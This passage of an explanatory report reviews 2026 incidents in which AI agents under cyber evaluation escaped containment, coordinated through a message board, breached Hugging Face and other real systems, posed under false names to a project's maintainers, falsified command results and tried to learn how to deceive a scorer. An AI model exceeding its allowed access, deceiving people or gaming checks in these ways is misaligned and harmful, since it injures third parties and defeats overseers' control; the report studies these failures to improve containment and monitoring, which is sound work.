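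| July 19 | Agents take over the machine under the package server and enter OpenAI's cloud systems | Host boundary of the server failed | OpenAI's monitoring; responders stopped the tests |

The misuse began in training runs unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's list of events dates the first stray file to April 20, but its narrative starts on May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access to open them. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents, but failed and left a file on the server in the process. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It guessed that another run might have the file and left a request on the server. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board.

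Under this report's definitions, the message board was at first a scope violation, because the agents used a credential that OpenAI had given them and broke no barrier. It contributed to an escape on May 26, when agents relied partly on information from the board to exploit a flaw in the server and reach outside addresses.

According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw activity on the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The Indian Express reports instead that the agents went on for two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

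A clearer warning came on June 26, when ExploitGym agents found a zero-day in the way the server renewed logins and used it to make themselves administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

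This was probably the best chance to prevent the July attack, because the responders had already identified the service that made it possible. OpenAI does not explain the decision. One plausible reason is that scanning looks normal in a test where agents are told to attack. A cyber range has the same problem, so its monitoring needs a list of the exercise's addresses to make an alert about any other address stand out.

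The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic made the server unavailable late on July 4. Responders then found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The rebuilt server was still connected to the internet, and many runs still shared it.

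### From the package server to Hugging Face

The repairs held for about two days. Agents tried three times to reach outside addresses on July 6 and failed, but shortly after midnight on July 8 one of them opened a public website through the rebuilt server. The earliest ExploitGym transcripts in the outside review begin about three hours before that.

The agents set up a new message board the same day, this time writing their messages into the names of folders in the server's cache, which required only the permissions for installing packages. Isolating the runs would therefore have taken more than separate credentials for each one. It would have required separate servers, or a server on which agents could not write anything. About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 95% of the agents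 in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On July 9, two agents independently gained administrator rights on the VM hosting their containers. One tried to reach the internet from the VM, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. It then reached the internet through the package server. Other agents had done the same the day before, so agents did not need to break out of their containers to get online.

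The agents next looked for a more convenient base outside OpenAI and found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open without a login. The application ran CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The agents took control of the customer's container, but Modal says that its own platform and isolation held. A laboratory that rents its sandboxes therefore can't rely on the provider's isolation to protect an application that accepts commands from anyone, because that isolation only protects other customers.

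On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while the reviewers mention two working ones. Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's processing servers reveal their files, which contained more credentials. That afternoon, another agent got those servers to run its commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's server clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

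About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. It is unknown how much longer the intrusion would have lasted at full strength.

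### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals. Commercial AI models then refused to help analyse the attack because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to autonomous agents running on an unknown model. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive later said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

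OpenAI contacted Hugging Face soon after the disclosure, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to July 17, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, dates it to July 16.

At 12:03 on July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to discover what had happened. Agents had regained administrator rights on the package server, one group by using keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's cache. In the five and a half hours between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over the machine beneath the server's container, which they escaped through a publicly known kernel flaw. Container benchmarks test the same outdated-kernel weakness, but in the agent's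 sandbox rather than in a supporting service.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside. It warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies then realised that they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21.

In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But Reuters' sources, relayed in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was contained. OpenAI's August report largely supports the sources. Its security team did discover anomalous activity, but six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI describes that activity as separate. The same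 sources said that the agents first broke out between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's dates show that this happened earlier.

The companies also describe the damage differently. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. According to the timeline, the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and CyberGym. OpenAI's list is longer, but it includes Hugging Face's own code, credentials and internal services, which are not customer content, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" throughout because it could not tell from its logs that hundreds of separate runs were involved.

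### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Most of the agents that looked for a way out were working on tasks they could not solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never received a correct answer from any model across many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the named vulnerability. In the task given to the agent that founded the main board, for example, the program discarded the vulnerable code's output, so the vulnerability could not reveal the flag. The creators' estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, possibly because models sometimes captured a flag by an unintended route.

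An impossible task pushes an agent towards the boundary in steps. When the intended method fails, the agent looks for other versions of the program or for published attacks. Both searches lead to the package server because it is the only service that can supply outside material. There the agent finds traces of other agents, and together they continue a search that it might have abandoned alone. Nearly the same sequence occurred in May with the spreadsheet and the protein database.

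OpenAI gave agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, some far larger than its public products offer, and the share that joined the message board rose with the allowance. Since OpenAI set the allowances, the pattern cannot simply reflect stuck agents choosing to work longer. A larger allowance gives an agent more time to exhaust the legitimate methods and come across the board. Laboratories want long runs because, as the container tests showed, success rises with the token limit. Raising the limit also makes an escape more likely, so a barrier that held in short runs needs testing again before long ones.

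Training had also prepared the research model to behave this way. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training sometimes rewarded answers it had reached by breaking into parts of its environment. OpenAI found that such probing increased over one training run. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Part of the training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. An insecure training environment can therefore teach a model habits it carries into later tests.

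Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI and Hugging Face had at first described the motive as theft of the test solutions. Within hours of founding the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for any task. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reviewers did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap. They also report that OpenAI was running no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

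The agents knew that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did, and one refused to take part. More than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did. Some saw no way to reach anyone. The fault-reporting tool in Anthropic's Siren test addresses that problem. ExploitGym's agents especially needed such a tool, because for many of them the correct answer was that the task was broken.

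OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Although the scale was unusual, the individual causes were not. Impossible tasks had appeared by accident in at least two other training runs, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot make every task solvable at the scale of its training. An evaluator who builds a range faces a similar problem because a good range should be too hard for current models, but a person can at least confirm before the run that a solution exists.

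### The immediate fixes

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM. It initially denied them all outbound network access. It blocked their access to the package server, then removed the server from that environment. It also cut connections to the web cache and prevented workloads from opening new routes in from the internet, as agents had done on July 19. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

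The network measures dealt with the route to Hugging Face, and removing the server also ended the message board. The microVMs did not affect that route, but they are still worthwhile because agents did break out of their containers. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog has confirmed a fix for the zero-day, but a patched server would still be an indirect path for any agent that found the next flaw, as happened within days of the first repair. Without a package server, evaluators have to install the necessary software in the sandbox before the run or supply it by some narrower means. OpenAI took up this problem when it rebuilt the environment in the autumn.

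Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's experiments partly support this view. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products. Telling an agent to stay within bounds also interferes with a capability test much less than a filter that blocks attacks. But instructions cannot replace a barrier, because agents in ExploitGym were already instructed to use only the named vulnerability, and many looked for ways to hide that they had disobeyed.

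According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while it reasons, and looks for signs of cheating or escape. The dates are consistent with this claim, since more than three days passed between the first internet access on July 8 and the first leak from a Hugging Face server on July 11. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and some assumed that nobody recorded their thoughts.

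The claim remains a reconstruction. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after it knew what to look for, and the outside reviewers did not test the claim. A model that hid its intentions would also be harder to catch. The record of an agent's commands is of limited help, because the reviewers found falsified command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small experiments. But OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, and neither account resolves the difference.

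The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

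## Test ranges open to the internet: the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, summer 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a package server before they could attack Hugging Face. In the other incidents that came to light that summer, the agents already had internet access. AISI had connected its cyber ranges to the internet on purpose, while Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers, had left its test environment connected by mistake. In both cases, agents attacked real people or organisations.

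These were scope violations rather than escapes, because nothing blocked the agents from reaching the internet. Irregular's tests come closer to an escape because the developers intended them to run offline, although nothing enforced this. Blocking outbound connections would have prevented the violations in both cases, but a stronger VM would have made no difference.

### The Institute's 122 runs

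From July 25 to 28, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It instructed the models to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. The table is based on AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
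|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's run also used a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public view. In its other unsanctioned action, Sol exposed to the internet a server in its test environment that held attack code for software on the range. There is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

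In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words from the scenario and found a real open-source project, which it apparently took to be connected to the task, according to Willison's (2026) summary of AISI's technical report. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code to the project and emailed both maintainers under false names. A suspicious outsider tried the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. SC Media reports that this person then warned a maintainer. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

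On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. AISI had only general monitoring and nothing built to watch this test as it ran, so the alert depended on the agent choosing an unusual route. If the agent had contacted the same people over ordinary web connections, AISI might have learned of it only from the transcripts or from a complaint.

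AISI found several causes besides the open connection. The prompt listed the networks in scope and, according to OpenAI, named several systems as out of scope, but it set no limits on using the internet. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* that the agents went well beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within scope. ExploitGym's unsolvable tasks had similarly led OpenAI's agents to look for solutions outside the task. But some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had all the instructions they needed, so a correct prompt would not have prevented every case.

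AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its VM. This is weak evidence that the VM was secure or that the agents showed restraint, because an agent that already has internet access gains little by breaking out.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is giving its ranges the fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already had, and adding monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a run. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

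### Irregular's misconfigured environment

Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. It typically has to run thousands of simulations on a new model within two or three days. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular gave the model the name of the fictional company and the internal addresses of its simulated systems. A real website had the same name, but Irregular's background check had missed it.

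In the vast majority of runs, models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, usually after hundreds of steps, a model tried the real website instead. The environment was connected to the internet, so the site responded. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular concludes that most of the strongest models could easily have broken into it.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. On July 30 it reported three incidents, involving six runs, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

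A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as severe, according to its later assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

Other developers had similar cases. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. In early August, Meta said that a "misconfiguration" by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it altered the victim's internal environment, according to The Information's sources, cited in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another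 company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Google had known since July but did not think the intrusions warranted disclosure, according to a news report quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026).

| Model | What led it to a real system | What it did there | How it ended |
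|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Gained administrator access and read one person's data | It used up its tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the target | Took credentials and reached a database; in one run, probably deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
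| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated instructions named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Anthropic research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems at nearby network addresses | It recognised a real company and stopped |
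| OpenAI model | The target's name matched a real website | Exploited the site and used credentials it found | Not disclosed |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not disclosed | Exploited a flaw in a third-party service | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini (three companies) | Not disclosed | Guessed passwords in one case and used publicly posted credentials in two | It recognised real companies and stopped |

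An open connection was evidently enough to cause an incident even when no names clashed. Irregular nevertheless maintains that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single scenario. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which two of the three incidents it first reported, the software package and the neighbouring systems, did not involve the name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly argues that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Woodward also notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash of names: human error, the obscurity of the website, and the registration of new domains after a test is written. Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last.

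Several of the agents had no internet access from their own machines. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection, but Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the task. The research model routed its traffic through the machines it had been told to attack, which were online, and the early Opus 4.6 found the same path. An evaluator who checked only the agent's container would have concluded that three of Anthropic's four scenarios were offline. The simulated victims on a range need the same outbound restrictions as the attacker.

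Opus 4.6's case also shows the value of a working abort command. When the model realised that it had made its task impossible, it tried to abort, but Anthropic had misconfigured the command. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working abort command and a promise that using it would carry no penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four steps of finding its target gone.

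Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations affected in its first report, and neither had noticed anything, so they could not have limited the damage. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first count was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At these rates, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can still expect some incidents. Irregular points out that such rare incidents are also hard to find, because nearly everything in the logs of an attack exercise looks suspicious.

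Irregular says it has fixed the environment, expanded its manual reviews and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It has also promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI intends to contribute. The Record noted that Irregular gave no publication date, and the paper had apparently not been published by early December 2026.

### Why the internet can look like a simulation

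An agent told it is offline has good reason to treat a real system as simulated, because every machine it can reach should then belong to the exercise. Any server that responds is a possible target, and one with the target's name is the most likely one. Realistic details do little to correct the mistake, because designers try to make ranges look real. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of these incidents, therefore stresses that the live connection contradicted what the developer had told the model.

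To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation. If it then sees something twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation, such as a genuine-looking registration page, it should still be 98% sure. It would need seven independent signs of that strength before the real internet became more likely than a simulation. So the first attack on a real system may be an honest mistake, but an agent that sees dozens of such signs should conclude that it is on the real internet.

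Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones because their training data ends before the test. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that someone had staged the environment. It also failed to recognise the genuine authorities that issued the websites' security certificates.

This explains AISI's incident much less well, because AISI openly gave its agents internet access. According to Inside AI Policy, the technical report suggests that the agents at one point recognised the site they were using as the real GitHub.

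### What the agents knew

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it classed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It has since withdrawn that account, saying that it relied too much on the models' written reasoning and that this reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, without its context, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps.

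Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

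Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, it said that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it was authorised to attack. It reasoned that the company must have agreed to take part because the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that nobody had. In replays, evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut how often it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut this to zero.

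The research model investigated at length whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. It eventually decided to stop, which Anthropic presented in July as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within the next ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision may have been luck. Google reports that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but no comparable analysis of those runs has been published.

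It remains uncertain how much any of these models "knew". A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its choices, and the models' answers changed with the wording of the questions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described them as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubts in the models' internal activity, but it considers those results weak. It relied heavily on language models to classify the transcripts, and it was investigating its own products. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. AISI's analysis of its own agents is also inconclusive.

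In the replays, telling a model plainly what it may not touch worked much better than making it more obvious that the environment was real, but the effect faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The runs in these incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a scope statement at the start would have been hundreds of steps earlier by the time it mattered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly concludes from the AISI and Irregular cases that a written scope statement cannot replace a network boundary.

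Newer models behave better but are still unsafe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor too. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's account misled them into treating nothing real as being at stake. Anthropic's monitors that can block actions during a run caught these behaviours reliably in its tests. Checking outbound connections against a list of the range's own addresses avoids the problem because it does not depend on the model's honesty.

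### Should a test range have internet access?

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and look things up, as a human attacker can. Without that access, a model might score too low, and the developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Irregular makes the same case for what it calls controlled internet access, without which some of its scenarios would be less realistic. Schneier defends the testing itself, arguing that criminals will use these models whether or not anyone has tested them. That is a good argument for testing attack skills, but it does not show that the tests must run on the open internet.

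However, the people who bear the risk of open access have not agreed to it. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Open access can also spoil the measurement it is supposed to improve. Once AISI's agents could find what other agents had left online, their runs no longer measured what a single agent could do alone. The benefit was also smaller than it seems, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI said the model's outside actions were unnecessary for completing the task. Irregular's incidents do not support open access, because the developers had never intended those tests to be online.

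Considering what the agent needs the internet for resolves much of the disagreement. The agent only has to receive data to download a tool or read documentation, whereas the worst actions in AISI's tests and in the Mythos 5 incident were opening accounts, publishing code and writing to strangers, which all required sending data out. A list of permitted sites can't allow one and block the other, because GitHub and the public package registry are used for both. The network controls would have to allow downloads from such sites but block logins and uploads.

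Even this leaves an indirect path like OpenAI's package server, so it is safer to copy the tools into the range before the run. An agent will sometimes need a tool that nobody included, which may make its score slightly too low. The evaluator can partly correct for this by reading the failed runs and adding the missing tools. If the scenario involves deceiving people, the evaluator can simulate them too.

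Some questions may still justify a live connection, such as whether a model can find useful information about a target it has not seen before. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) proposes that evaluators of highly capable models record network traffic to catch violations promptly. They should also agree in advance how to pause the test, whom to notify, and which duties fall to the developer and which to the outside tester. Nobody had adequately settled the division of duties in Irregular's tests. Anthropic wrote the prompt, Irregular supplied the environment, and neither compared the two. Someone could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from every machine on the range, using every credential planted there.

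## Two simulated networks built for testing AI: Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, despite its name, simulates the office network of a research company. Its results are only indirectly relevant to infrastructure, in that an attacker often has to cross a similar office network before reaching a plant's controls. AISI's July incident took place on ranges other than these two.

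### How the institute builds a range

AISI's early automated tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent attacks a vulnerable server to find a flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's move to ranges, Ghanem (2025) says that many such challenges involve only Linux servers, in a handful of containers that can all reach one another, so the agent hardly has to explore. They also rarely include false trails or the monitoring that a real attacker would have to avoid.

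A range needs firewalls between its machines, several operating systems, and clues on different machines, such as a document that describes the layout of another part of the network. An industrial range may also need an emulated PLC, so that the evaluator can check whether the agent changed what the controller does. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

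AISI installed a hypervisor on dedicated physical servers and ran the ranges' simulated computers as VMs inside it. It decided against using containers with extra software to imitate firewalls, because containers would have made it hard to include Windows machines or realistic network monitoring. AISI chose VMs mainly for this realism, but they also strengthen the isolation. Ghanem adds that the set-up lets AISI run unpatched software fairly safely.

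### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It is one of AISI's earlier ranges, in which experts arranged vulnerabilities into a chain. An agent starts with the equivalent of a first foothold in the network and must get through every step to complete the range. Some steps involve ordinary office technology rather than industrial equipment.

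The range omits several things that would make a real plant harder to attack. No defenders watch the network, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The machines and services are simulated, so no operator can notice a wrong reading and intervene, and a completed attack does not show what would happen to real equipment. Testbeds with physical equipment exist for that purpose.

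In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It had just become the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the range. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, and no other model had completed it by then.

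AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. The Cooling Tower attack is therefore possible, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. The result also predates the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, so it probably understates what the strongest models of December 2026 could do on an industrial range.

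The sequence of results matters more for containment than the score. A laboratory that had relaxed its isolation because the model failed in April would have been relying on an outdated result within weeks, even though no new model had appeared. The failure was also a poor basis for judging industrial skill, since the model never got far enough to show any. Laboratories should reassess their isolation for each new checkpoint they test and treat a failure on a range as applying only to one version of a model under one token limit.

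### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route to the target. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route, according to a summary relayed in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

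Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest public description outside AISI's own report. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate parts for corporate work, system management and research. Each of the three has its own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, so an attacker who controls the office computers does not automatically control the research systems. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, reserves a separate workstation for administrators, and runs software that blocks malicious programs.

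An agent starts on a Linux machine with security tools. It has network access but no login to the company's systems. AISI gives it the objective but no hints. The agent succeeds if it submits the correct password hash (a stored, scrambled form of a password) for the research network's main administrator account. The test ends there, so it doesn't measure whether the agent could go on to steal research or damage systems, as TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* points out.

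| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its slowest took nearly 59 hours. The costs cover only the use of the model at OpenAI's public prices, not the computers that hosted the range or the system that monitored the agents, so they are closer to what an attacker would pay than to the cost of a safe test. Even a perfect score in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

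AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models treated the hardened services as research problems, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Several of AISI's caveats make the result less impressive than it looks in the table. AISI had again switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated defences but no human or AI security team to respond. Its software lacked the updates released since September 2026. The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that accumulate in a real company. Not all of these omissions help the attacker, since forgotten systems and careless users often provide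 a way in.

AISI turned off a Windows protection that uses virtualisation to keep login secrets apart from the rest of the operating system, because it worked poorly in the nested VMs AISI uses to build its ranges. The agents' objective was itself a login secret, so it may have been easier to obtain than on a real network. An evaluator who adds a layer of VMs for containment should check which of the range's own defences stop working and report them with the score.

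However, AISI describes the results as a minimum. It did not give the models a human guide, and it says that larger budgets or better supporting software might improve their results. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. This view is reasonable, because many real networks are less well protected than Zero Energy.

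### The router error

AISI had intended the agents to start outside the company, where they would have had to break into one of its outward-facing machines before going further. But a misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the range and so reach protected internal services directly, though they still had no login. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying that the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise".

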